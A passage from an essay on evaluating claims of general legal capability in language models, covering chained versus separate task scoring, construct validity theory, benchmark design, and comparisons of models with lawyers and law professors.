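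Mik doubts that a "list of representative tasks" could exist at all. Critics of general language benchmarks had argued that a fair test of language understanding might need hundreds or thousands of tasks. Her legal example is *LegalBench*, which had 162 tasks when she wrote. Many of them are very narrow, but their number troubles her more. She suggests that it might be better to test whether LLMs can reason by analogy than whether they can classify one kind of clause. She still accepts that some clear measures are useful, because legal skill is so hard to evaluate.

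A test could in principle represent legal work with a limited number of tasks, just as an opinion poll can represent millions of people with a sample of a thousand. But a pollster knows which population to sample from, and law has no agreed list of tasks. A test designer could instead sample from a defined body of work, such as one year's files at a legal aid office, and limit the claim to work of that kind.

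Mik's doubt also applies to chains of connected steps. A model's success in handling a deposit dispute from the first interview to the final letter is no evidence of how well it would handle merger negotiations, so people who test whole matters still have to choose which ones to test.

### What a chain adds

The main reason for testing connected steps is that later steps use the results of earlier ones. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found that models were less likely to judge a legal issue correctly when they had missed or misjudged the smaller issues beneath it. The earlier mistakes may have caused the later ones, but a difficult case could also cause both.

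*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around such connections. The test's rules come from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and summaries of books, so it concerns rules in general, not just law. Each of its 96 scenarios requires five rules, which the model must pick out of a pool of 200. Separate scores measure whether the model found the right rules, whether it applied them correctly and how good its answer was.

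Eleven models took the test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On average, they earned 91% of the points for not inventing facts but only 14% of the points for following the connections between steps. Average scores for the whole answer fell as the longest line of dependent steps grew:

| Steps in the longest line | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 68 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 4 | 31 |

Finding the rules was part of the difficulty, but about three-quarters of the answers that cited all five correct rules still contained a mistake in connecting the steps.

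Yu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes, which let them work through a problem before answering, wherever they could. The scores might be considerably higher with those modes on. The test also awards points for matching a reference chain, so a good answer that reasoned differently could lose points. Still, separate rule-application scores would not have shown the fall from 68 to 31.

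Steps can also conflict. Yu and colleagues give the example of a shop that refunds items within seven days, refuses refunds for opened items and makes an exception for defective ones. A customer returns an opened, defective kettle on the fifth day. Applying each rule correctly on its own gives "yes", "no" and "yes". The right answer depends on knowing that the third rule overrides the second.

Many legal questions require a chain of connected steps. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on UK immigration requirements, an insurance wording and an invented statute on spacecraft. The models correctly answered all 43 scenarios about the English-language requirement, which an applicant can meet in several ways, but they failed on exceptions nested inside other exceptions. A battery of separate tasks could include nested exceptions as another question type, so this result supports asking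 harder questions as much as it supports testing chains of steps.

Mistakes can also spread. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could look up a number for each word they received and keep a running total. The models had the numbers and exact instructions. Most got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free by the fifteenth turn.

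Sinha and colleagues then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Models that reason at length before answering largely escaped this effect, so it is not inherent to language models. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. However, the task was to keep a running total, which is much simpler than advising a tenant.

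Sometimes a mistake in one step does not affect later steps. *LawThinker* (2026) gives an example in which a model cites an article of law that does not apply and still reaches the same outcome as a method that checks its sources. A grader who looked only at the outcome would miss the error, but it would still cause trouble for a lawyer who copied the citation into a court filing.

Scoring a chain well therefore requires checking both the steps and the links between them. *LexReward* (2026) has its reviewers check that premises come before the inferences that depend on them, that no essential step is missing, and that facts or legal grounds support each inference. These criteria apply to a model's written reasoning, which may differ from the process that produced its answer.

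### Average and product

Suppose a model handles deposit disputes in four steps, and that testers have measured each one separately:

| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Establishing the facts | 0.90 |
| Finding the rule | 0.90 |
| Applying the rule | 0.80 |
| Drafting the letter | 0.95 |

The average is 0.89, which looks like a good result. But if the letter is right only when all four steps are right, and a failure at one step makes failure at another neither more nor less likely, the success rates have to be multiplied:

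$$0.90\times0.90\times0.80\times0.95\approx0.62$$

The same model therefore scores 89% as a collection of tasks and sends a bad letter in 38 disputes out of 100.

The gap grows with the number of steps. Sinha and colleagues show that if a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, its chance of a perfect run falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error, and at 99.9% this rises to about 693. A small improvement on a set of separate tasks can therefore mean a large improvement on long assignments.

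*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks, most of them in software. If every subtask has to succeed and the risk of failure per minute of work is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. A model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

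The 0.62 figure assumes that failures at the four steps are independent, which may well be false. In 100 disputes, the model fails at the four steps 10, 10, 20 and 5 times. If each failure occurs in a different dispute, 45 letters are bad and the success rate is 0.55. If all the other failures occur in the 20 disputes where the model misapplies the rule, only 20 letters are bad and the rate is 0.80. The four scores are consistent with any success rate from 0.55 to 0.80.

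Suppose the testers now give the model complete disputes and count the good letters. The result could mean several things:

| Share of good letters | What could explain it |
|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Some steps go better with the whole file at hand, or a wrong step does not always spoil the letter |
| Between 0.62 and 0.80 | The failures fall on the same difficult disputes, or the model corrects some of its mistakes |
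| Between 0.55 and 0.62 | The failures fall on different disputes, or the steps get in each other's way |
| Below 0.55 | Some steps go worse inside the whole, or the job includes something that the four tests left out |

A mixture of easy and hard disputes can produce a result above 0.62 even without coordination between steps, such as using one step to check another. Suppose the steps do not help each other in any dispute, and half the disputes are so simple that the model gets every step right. In the other half, it succeeds at the four steps with rates of 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.90. The average rate for each step is the same as before, but the overall success rate is now 0.67.

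Research on AI agents has run into the same difficulty. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up his assumption of a constant failure rate after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot establish such a decline. The overall curve would look the same if each task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were harder than others.

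If the model attempted each dispute in the mixed example twice, it would succeed both times on 56% of them, compared with 45% if all disputes were equally hard. Repeated runs can therefore show that the disputes differ in difficulty, but not whether the model used one step to improve another.

A result below 0.62 is also hard to interpret. It might suggest that the model can do the steps but cannot connect them. Zhang and Gray report an apparent example. GPT-5 always found the differences between two cases and judged the role of a single difference correctly 92% of the time, but when asked to find every difference that mattered, it was completely right only 23% of the time.

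That last task requires several correct judgments. A model that assessed four differences, with a 92% chance of getting each one right, would get all four right about 72% of the time, still far above 23%. But each task had its own cases, generated to suit it, so those in the final task may have been harder. The result suggests a problem with combining steps but doesn't separate it from the difficulty of the cases.

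Performance can also fall when a model does several unrelated tasks at once. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved in all three attempts and put several unrelated ones into a single prompt. Claude Opus 5 scored about seven percentage points lower on difficult science questions when it received ten at once. The models spent less reasoning on each problem as the number of problems grew, and performance fell most on the problems that needed the most reasoning. A model might likewise do worse on a whole dispute than on its parts simply because it has more to do.

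Zhao found a similar effect in four experiments with two open models. When the models had to complete twice as many steps, they did worse on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of information in the prompt. Testing a step alone may therefore overstate how often models complete it within a longer job. If so, the prediction of 0.62 was wrong.

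Testers could get better evidence of coordination by changing one step and seeing how the others change. For example, they could alter the file so that the tenant returned the keys on March 15 instead of March 1, which would mean the landlord's list was on time. A model that connects its steps should then drop the argument about the deadline, keep the argument about ordinary wear and perhaps advise the client to settle for less. If it still claims that the list was late, its letter does not depend on the facts, even if its scores are high.

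### Two tests for two questions

The dispute between the stack and the chain seems less deep when we consider who needs each result. A law firm that wants help only with finding court decisions needs the score for that task. The tenant, who has no lawyer to check the steps, needs to know how often the whole letter is right. The 0.90 for finding the rule and the 0.62 for the complete dispute can both be accurate, and Yu and colleagues report the parts and the whole separately for this kind of reason.

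On this view, Liu and colleagues are right that a collection of scores leaves out coordination, but they go too far when they deny that legal intelligence involves a collection of tasks. A model that coordinated steps perfectly only in housing disputes would still lack general legal capability, and batteries of tasks are the easier way to test for breadth.

If every step must succeed for the letter to be good, the success rate for whole disputes can't exceed the rate for the weakest step in those disputes. A model that completes 90% of them correctly must therefore be at least 90% reliable at each step. But a model that is 90% reliable at each of four steps could get as few as 60% of the letters right. A low score on a necessary step can therefore be strong evidence against a claim that a model can handle whole matters, but high scores on all the steps are not enough to establish that claim.

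## What a claim of general legal capability has to establish

Psychologists have long had to work out what a test score shows about the person who earned it. When an employer gives typists a typing test, the score is easy to interpret because typing is the job. An anxiety questionnaire is harder to interpret because nobody can observe anxiety directly and the answers might reflect something else. General legal capability is more like anxiety, because it covers work that no one has tested and there is no single score that everyone accepts as a definitive measure of it.

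### What makes a score valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as an attribute that researchers assume people have and expect to affect test results.

Their example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead. Further studies can separate the two. If high scorers also seem tense to their friends, and the scores are unrelated to social class or career plans, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

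This method needs a theory that predicts what the scores should and should not correlate with. Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of predictions a nomological network. One for legal ability might predict that experienced lawyers outscore first-year students, that answers do not score higher just for being longer, and that a model's advice about the deposit stays the same when testers change the color of the carpet. People also have to roughly agree on what the construct means. If one reader thinks legal ability includes interviewing clients and another does not, a written exam may convince only the second reader.

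Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what a score means, not of the test itself. On that view, we can't judge whether a legal benchmark is valid until we specify what we want to conclude from its scores. Messick describes two main threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as a legal exam does if it includes no drafting. Scores can also reflect something other than that ability. A rigid answer format can make a test harder for reasons unrelated to law, and familiar material can make it too easy. Messick gives the example of a musician who happens to know the piece in a sight-reading test. A model that saw the exam questions in training has the same advantage.

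It is not always obvious which abilities fall outside legal capability. The ability to read a long, badly organized lease has little to do with knowing the law, but lawyers need it to do their job well.

Theorists also disagree about whether a construct has to be something real. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this too demanding for LLMs, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach. Much of this dispute does not need to be settled before claiming that a model does many kinds of legal work well, because that claim is about the model's results, whatever produces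 them. The dispute matters more if someone also claims that a single legal ability produces those results.

### The steps from a score to a claim

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validation as an argument in which whoever relies on a score states the inferences they are making and defends each one. The main inferences are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and, if someone will act on the result, a decision.

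In a hypothetical test, a model writes letters for 40 invented deposit disputes and graders pass 33 of them, or 82.5%. The scoring inference is that the graders passed the letters a good housing lawyer would have been willing to send. Generalization extends the result from these 40 disputes to others of the same kind. Even if the testers drew the 40 at random, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Extrapolation extends the result to real disputes, in which the tenant may forget to mention when she returned the keys. The decision might be to let tenants send the letters without a lawyer's check, which depends on how much harm a bad letter could do and whether the alternative is a lawyer or no letter at all.

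Expanding the test to 4,000 disputes would shrink the margin of error to about 1.2 points, but it wouldn't improve the graders or make real tenants less forgetful. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) develops a related idea for AI agents by modeling how weaknesses compound across the stages of an automated evaluation.

The further a claim goes beyond the test, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer who claims that a model can answer such questions mainly has to show that the set covers the subjects properly and that the result holds up elsewhere. A developer who claims that the model can answer scientific questions in general should also show that GPQA scores predict results on other measures, such as real graduate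 exams. A claim about general reasoning needs all of this, plus evidence that the test measures reasoning and not specialized knowledge or memory.

Salaudeen and colleagues also point out that a test can support a modest claim even if it fails to support an ambitious one. This seems right for law, where an exam that can't establish general legal capability may still be good evidence that a model answers exam questions on Chinese criminal procedure.

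AI researchers often skip these steps. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covered machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. Most legal benchmarks come from that field, but the review missed those published in specialist legal venues.

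### Requirements for a legal claim

Anyone who claims general legal capability for a model should first name the jurisdictions, areas of law and level of work the claim covers. The level matters because a trainee's research memo and a partner's advice on whether to settle are very different jobs. Hu and colleagues list separate benchmarks for the United States, South Korea, Switzerland and China, and count mismatched jurisdictions among the errors that can mislead lawyers who use LLMs. Anyone making the claim should also say whether the model can search for sources. Bean and colleagues recommend naming what a test excludes, which in law might be court appearances and client interviews.

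The tasks should then be a fair sample of that work. Many designers instead use whatever material is easy to get, such as exams. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's success on it would therefore not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Bar exam writers similarly simplify their questions by supplying the relevant facts.

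Testers should hold back whole kinds of work as well as individual questions. New questions about leases show whether a model can handle leases, but not whether it can handle anything else. The fairest check is to draw some kinds of work at random and keep them secret from the developer until the test. (An LLM has probably read something about every area of law, so this ensures only that no one tuned it for those kinds.)

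The number of kinds matters a great deal. Suppose a model is incompetent at one kind of legal work in five. If testers draw three kinds at random from a long list, the chance that they miss every weak one is

$$0.8^3\approx0.51$$

With fourteen kinds, the chance falls to about 4%. Passing surprise tests in three areas of law is therefore weak evidence of generality.

When answers are open-ended, the grades have to agree with expert judgment. A good check of the grading would include answers meant to mislead the grader, such as a polished three-page letter with the wrong deadline and a curt one with the right deadline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI assistance can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity".

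Results should also carry over to other tests and eventually to real work. Freiesleben notes that if two teams independently build good tests of the same task, the scores should correlate strongly. If they don't, at least one of the tests is probably measuring something else. Even a strong correlation between two exams doesn't show that either predicts how a model will perform with a real client.

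High scores can have several explanations other than legal ability, and testers can look for each:

| Rival explanation | Possible check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Write new questions of the same kind and difficulty | Scores fall on the new questions |
| Skill at the format | Put multiple-choice questions as open ones | Scores fall by more than the loss of lucky guesses explains |
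| Grader preference | Change the style of an answer but not its legal content | The grade changes |
| General ability alone | Compare legal scores with scores on non-legal tasks | Non-legal scores predict the legal ones almost completely |

Contamination is a practical worry. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, which they think is probably due to contamination. Training on exam-style questions is a subtler case. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's point that a test is still a good measure if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but a poor one if only the score improves. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on bar questions should check whether the model also gets better at legal work such as writing letters to landlords.

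General ability could also explain a model's high scores on legal tests. That explanation would weaken the claim that the scores reflect a distinct legal ability, but not the claim that the model does legal work competently. A tenant doesn't care whether her letter is good because the model has a special legal skill or because it reads and reasons well about everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from LLM scores are often proxies for model size.

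Anyone who claims that a model has general legal capability should say in advance what would refute the claim. Cronbach and Meehl hold that nobody can keep claiming that a test reflects a construct "in the face of recurrent negative results". But someone can always blame a bad result on the test instead of the theory. Freiesleben thinks that, for now, researchers should often suspect the benchmark first. That is sensible advice, but a company selling a model could also use it to dismiss bad results. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting standards of evidence before testing where feasible. For example, a developer could announce that the claim fails if the model passes fewer than 80% of the assignments in any held-back area of law, as judged by two lawyers who practice in that area.

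### Four claims with one name

People who speak of legal general intelligence may be making any of four claims. The table gives the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence needed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | The model is competent at many legal tasks | Good scores on a fair sample of tasks, including held-back kinds | Poor scores on several held-back kinds |
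| Unified | One law-specific ability explains the scores | Scores on different legal tests rise and fall together across many models, beyond what general ability and model size explain | Legal scores have nothing in common beyond what non-legal scores predict |
| Transferable | Learning one legal subtask helps with others | Training on one subtask improves others more than the same amount of non-legal training does | Only the trained subtask improves, or non-legal training helps just as much |
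| Integrated | The subtasks combine in whole assignments | Good finished work on complete assignments, with changes in the facts carried through to the advice | Good scores on the steps but bad finished work |

These claims run roughly from the weakest to the strongest, and the broad claim implies none of the others. A developer could build twenty separate programs, one for each of twenty legal subtasks, and put them behind a single chat window. If each program scored 90%, the system would be broad, but the programs would have no ability in common, and improving the tax program would do nothing for the lease program. The system also couldn't produce a reliable letter if nothing passed the date of the keys from the fact-finding program to the drafting program.

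A list of one model's scores could not settle the matter for an LLM either, even though an LLM is a single network rather than twenty programs. The unified claim is about how scores vary together across many models, so one model's scores cannot test it. Transfer is a change caused by learning, which a single round of testing cannot reveal. The list also cannot establish integration, because good scores on separate steps can go with poor results on whole letters, as the deposit example showed.

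The stronger claims do not all imply one another. If the developer of the twenty programs added a good coordinator, the system might complete whole assignments without any single legal ability behind them. A client who wants finished work in many areas needs a model that is broad and integrated, but does not directly need the unified or transferable claims to be true. Those two claims still matter because if one ability explained performance across law, or if learning one subtask reliably helped with others, we would have more reason to expect the model to succeed on work that nobody has tested.

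### When an average hides a weakness

Even the broad claim depends on how testers combine the scores. Here are two invented models tested in five areas of law:

| | Scores in the five areas | Mean | Lowest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 95, 95, 95, 95, 40 | 84 | 40 | 22 |
| Even model | 84, 84, 84, 84, 84 | 84 | 84 | 0 |

If each score is the percentage of matters handled correctly, and each model handles 200 matters in every area, both will make 160 mistakes in 1,000 matters. The even model makes 32 in each area, while the uneven model makes 120 in one area and 10 in each of the other four.

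Which model is better depends on who is using it. A law firm that never works in the fifth area should choose the uneven model, which is right 95% of the time on everything the firm does. A member of the public may not know which area her problem belongs to, so she can't avoid the weak one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that averaging into a single risk score should not hide a serious weakness.

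The mean is a reasonable summary when mistakes are about equally serious in every area and the test has about the same mix of tasks as actual use. The minimum is better for a claim that a model is competent in every area, because a single bad area refutes it. The spread helps in guessing how the model will do in an untested area, because performance in a sixth area is much harder to predict for the uneven model than for the even one.

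A reliability floor is a success rate that the model must reach in every area or on every essential task. It suits work in which one kind of failure, such as missing a filing deadline, can undo the value of everything else. Where users will rely on each result, testers can also require the model to succeed on repeated attempts at the same task. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend stronger evidence where mistakes could do more harm, and note that a badly chosen threshold can make a claim invalid even when the measurement is perfect. An 80% floor might be acceptable for first drafts that a lawyer will correct, but it would be much too low for filing deadlines.

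A model's lowest score tends to fall as a test covers more areas of law, even if the model is equally good at all of them. Suppose its true success rate is 84% in every area and each area has 50 questions. By chance, the lowest of five scores will average about 78%, and the lowest of twenty will average about 74%. Testers can reduce this effect by using more questions in each area and allowing for the margin of error. They should also fix the list of areas before they see any results, because dividing tax into ten smaller areas can lower the minimum but never raise it.

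### Whether the standard is unfair to models

One might object that nobody asks this much of lawyers. American bar examiners test a selection of subjects, and a candidate can usually make up for a weak subject with a strong one. The examiners don't test her on unannounced areas of law or check whether she is merely good at exams. If she passes, she generally gets a license that covers nearly every kind of legal work.

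The examiners can infer competence from a score because they already know a lot about people. A candidate cannot have memorized millions of pages of old questions and answers. If she can explain a rule in one wording, she can almost certainly recognize it in another. She has usually spent three years in law school, and she may well begin her career under supervision. In Kane's terms, these facts are premises of the argument from her score to her competence, though nobody writes them down.

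For a model, some of these premises are false and others are unproven. Freiesleben argues that many conditions for validity depend on who takes the test, and gives contamination as an example. Bean and colleagues note that an exam for humans would rarely repeat a question in different wordings, but that tests for LLMs should, because LLMs are sensitive to small changes in wording.

The standard is the same for people and models, but a model's developer has to supply evidence for things that bar examiners can assume about human candidates. Developers might need less of this evidence if dozens of models that passed a short exam went on to do good legal work, since testers would then have some reason to trust the exam for the next model of a similar kind. Researchers also have to check the assumptions about people, including how well bar exam scores predict a lawyer's later work.

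Models are also much easier to test at length than people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* that an AI system can start each evaluation fresh and take tests orders of magnitude longer than a person could. It would be unreasonable to give a law graduate fourteen surprise exams, but for a model the main cost is paying people to write and grade them.

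The objection has some force against the most demanding standards, such as matching the best specialist in every field. Not every claim needs every kind of evidence. Messick allows for evidence that is impossible to get, provided the rest makes a compelling case. For example, a developer who cannot use confidential client files could test a model on invented ones, if practicing lawyers had confirmed that they were as messy as real files.

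## Scores on many legal tasks and comparisons with lawyers

The broad claim, that a model is competent at many kinds of legal work, depends on how wide a range of tasks it can do and how well it does them by a lawyer's standard. Most of the evidence about range comes from benchmarks that cover many legal tasks, while the evidence about quality comes mainly from studies that compare models with lawyers or law professors, usually on a few kinds of task.

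### What LegalBench samples

The best-known set of legal tasks in English is *LegalBench*, which has 162 tasks from 36 sources. Some were adapted from existing legal datasets, and legal professionals wrote others by hand. *LegalBench* asked contributors for tasks that either had a practical use or tested a kind of reasoning they found interesting. This is a good way to get questions lawyers take seriously, but what interests contributors may differ a good deal from lawyers' everyday work. The tasks lean toward American law, and many are probably closely related, since each source supplied more than four on average.

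Four of its six types of reasoning follow the steps of IRAC. The scheme depends on each step, when tested separately, still requiring the skill it requires in practice. This is doubtful for issue-spotting. In one task, a user of a legal aid forum writes that social services have asked for a year of bank records, and the model has to answer yes or no to whether the post concerns public benefits. The question already names the issue. The equivalent in the deposit dispute would be to ask whether the story raises a problem about a late list, which gives away what the tenant's lawyer had to notice.

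The tasks on reaching a conclusion also supply the rule. In one, the model reads that the Uniform Commercial Code covers sales of movable goods, while the common law covers real estate and services. It must then decide which of them governs Alice's sale of her bike to Bob for $50. To test rule application, the designers use the same tasks but ask for an explanation, which they score for correctness and for whether it contains any analysis.

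Every task has an answer that the designers regard as objectively correct. They left out cases with contested facts on which reasonable lawyers might disagree, which is understandable in a test that has to be easy to score. A high score is therefore evidence of a model's ability on legal questions with settled answers.

### Scores near the top of the scale

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, keeps a leaderboard for *LegalBench*. On October 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The model in twentieth place scored 85.30%. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, was only about four points behind the leader.

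At this level the test hardly separates one model from another. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored about two points lower than its predecessor, Grok 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash came within two points of the leader at about a twentieth of the price per word of input. These models may be about equally good at short legal questions. Some of the missing 11 or 12 points may also come from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key, in which case even a perfect lawyer would not reach 100%.

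The average can also hide weak areas. If every task counted equally, a model that was perfect on 124 tasks and guessed at random on 38 yes-or-no tasks would average about 88%. Because the leaderboard ranks models against an answer key, it doesn't show what a practicing lawyer would score.

LawBench, which Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) built for Chinese law, divides legal ability differently, with twenty tasks at three levels: remembering the law, understanding legal texts and applying the law to cases. These are the bottom three levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which LexGenius also used later. Fei and colleagues expected that a model would have to master the lower levels before it could excel at the higher ones. That expectation makes sense for a student, but a model that can search may apply a statute well without being able to recite it.

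LawBench also shows how available data can shape a test. Four of its eight application tasks require models to give criminal charges, prison terms or the sums involved in crimes, and several of its tasks come from a Chinese competition in legal AI. Fei and colleagues left out the task of finding similar cases because the documents were too long for most models at the time. Their results are now out of date, since GPT-4 scored highest of the 51 models tested.

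LEXam (2025) has multiple-choice and long-answer questions in English and German, taken from 340 exams in 116 law school courses. Its range of subjects is much closer to that of a law degree than LawBench's is. But law professors wrote the exams for students who had just taken the course, and the questions usually supply the facts, as bar questions do.

LegalBench divides legal ability by steps in an argument, LawBench by levels of thinking, and LEXam by course. A model could score evenly across the categories in one scheme and unevenly across those in another, so anyone who claims that a model has broad legal ability should say which scheme they are relying on.

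### The bar exam and the 90th percentile

The most famous comparison between a model and lawyers is now mainly of historical interest. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Many people took this to mean that it was better than nine out of ten lawyers.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez disputed the 90th-percentile figure, which came from approximate conversions based on the February sitting of the exam in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed the exam in July, a group that scores well below the usual candidates. Martínez estimated that the same score placed GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers. Among those who passed, the group most like lawyers, the estimate was about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

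GPT-4's answers were the same in all these comparisons, but its result went from "better than nearly everyone" to "slightly below the middle" as the comparison group changed. The low essay percentile is more relevant to breadth, because it suggests that GPT-4 was much closer to lawyers at picking answers than at writing them. Both *LegalBench* and LawBench present themselves partly as a remedy for reliance on bar exams, which they describe as a poor guide to how people use LLMs.

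Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and researchers can now compare them with stronger test-takers than people who have failed the bar exam.

### Sixteen professors and forty questions

The strongest recent evidence about level of performance comes from Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. They invited all sixty professors who had recently taught contract law from a particular textbook, and sixteen, from fourteen American law schools, took part. The professors submitted questions like those first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose forty, ten each on cases and statutes, legal doctrines, hypothetical disputes, and the policy behind the rules.

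Each professor then answered ten questions that someone else had written. The researchers asked them to spend about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all forty questions, and NotebookLM could consult the textbook. The researchers prompted both systems to write answers about as long as the professors'.

Finally, the professors compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They made 2,918 choices and could not declare a tie, and no pair contained two professors' answers. When an AI answer was paired with a professor's, they chose the AI answer 75% of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, and the lowest rate for any of them was 56%. The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to learning, and they flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12% of professors'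 answers.

The professors' results varied widely, which the averages don't show. The best professor won about 51% of contests against the AI systems and the worst won 3%. The professors' rates of harmful answers ranged from 1% to almost 40%. The models therefore performed about as well as the best professor in the group, and their advantage depends a lot on which professor they are compared with.

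Longer answers won more often, so the judges may have been influenced by style. But Salinas and colleagues found that AI answers won more often than their length, structure, tone and similar features would predict, so content probably mattered too. This doesn't rule out an effect of style, because the measures counted features of the wording and could not capture everything that makes prose persuasive.

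Law often has no single right answer, so the researchers also checked whether the professors applied a common standard. When two or more professors saw the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% to 68% on the rest. Salinas and colleagues found these figures clearly higher than the lowest agreement that the models' win rates would allow. Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, said in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* that AI had met the unwritten standard by which lawyers judge each other's arguments.

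Comparing the judges' agreement with chance is a tougher test, because two people who each picked Gemini's answer at random 76% of the time would agree about 63% of the time. By that test, the evidence that the judges share a common standard is good for policy questions and rather weak for the other three kinds. All sixteen judges preferred the AI answers, so that finding holds whether or not they share a standard, but the explanation for it depends on whether they do.

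The 2,918 comparisons aren't independent pieces of evidence about legal ability, because they concern only forty questions in one subject. The human answers were written quickly and from memory, so the study doesn't show how the models compare with a professor who has several hours and access to a library. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning answers are. Because ties were forbidden, answers that are always slightly better would win as often as answers that are always much better.

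Contract law was a convenient choice because nearly every American law student takes it, and it is probably also one of the subjects covered most in models' training data. NotebookLM was given the textbook but still ranked below the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. Salinas and colleagues suggest that the model may already have learned the material well enough without it. The result might not hold in a small or fast-changing field.

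The task was also narrow. The tenant's lease is a contract, and models like these could probably explain very well when a court will refuse to enforce a clause about cleaning. But the study did not require them to ask when she returned the keys, look up the local statute or decide whether her claim was worth pursuing. The evidence shows that the models perform at a high level on short explanations of American contract law. That is one of the many kinds of work the broad claim covers, and the researchers did not select it from them at random.

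Salinas and colleagues extended the ranking to newer models, using the LLM Llama-4 Maverick as the judge. All eleven AI systems beat the human average, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first. They had checked that this judge usually agreed with the majority of the professors, which matters because LLM judges can be badly wrong on legal work. In the Polish exam study *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, GPT-4o scored every model's written ruling higher than the human examiners did, missed most of the legal weaknesses they had found, and hardly distinguished the good rulings from the bad ones.

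### Other comparisons with lawyers

AI systems have also matched lawyers at legal research, which is part of lawyers' paid work and a different kind of task from the contract questions. Vals AI compared three specialized legal products and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers, and Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that the AI systems were at least as accurate as the lawyers.

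The tests took place in July 2025, so current systems are probably better. However, companies chose whether to take part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing because vendors that had agreed to an earlier version of the research test later withdrew. Companies that expect a bad result have reason to stay away, so the study is a poor guide to the average legal product. It is still good evidence that some AI systems can do this kind of research.

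*Judge AI* (2026) argues that many comparisons don't clearly define the human baseline. Some use students or research assistants, and it is unclear how they compare with experienced professionals. Others call a model "competent" without explaining what that means. The Stanford study does better on both counts because it names its comparison group and reports each member's results.

Trials of people working with AI provide a different kind of evidence. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a specialized legal tool or with no AI. Both tools made the students considerably more productive on five of the six tasks. Because the benefit varied by task, a single figure for "legal work" could mislead. But the trial tested the student and the tool together. A model that writes a good first draft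 can save a student hours even if it could never be trusted to finish the job, and the final result includes the student's corrections of the model's mistakes.

### Explaining the law and helping a person with it

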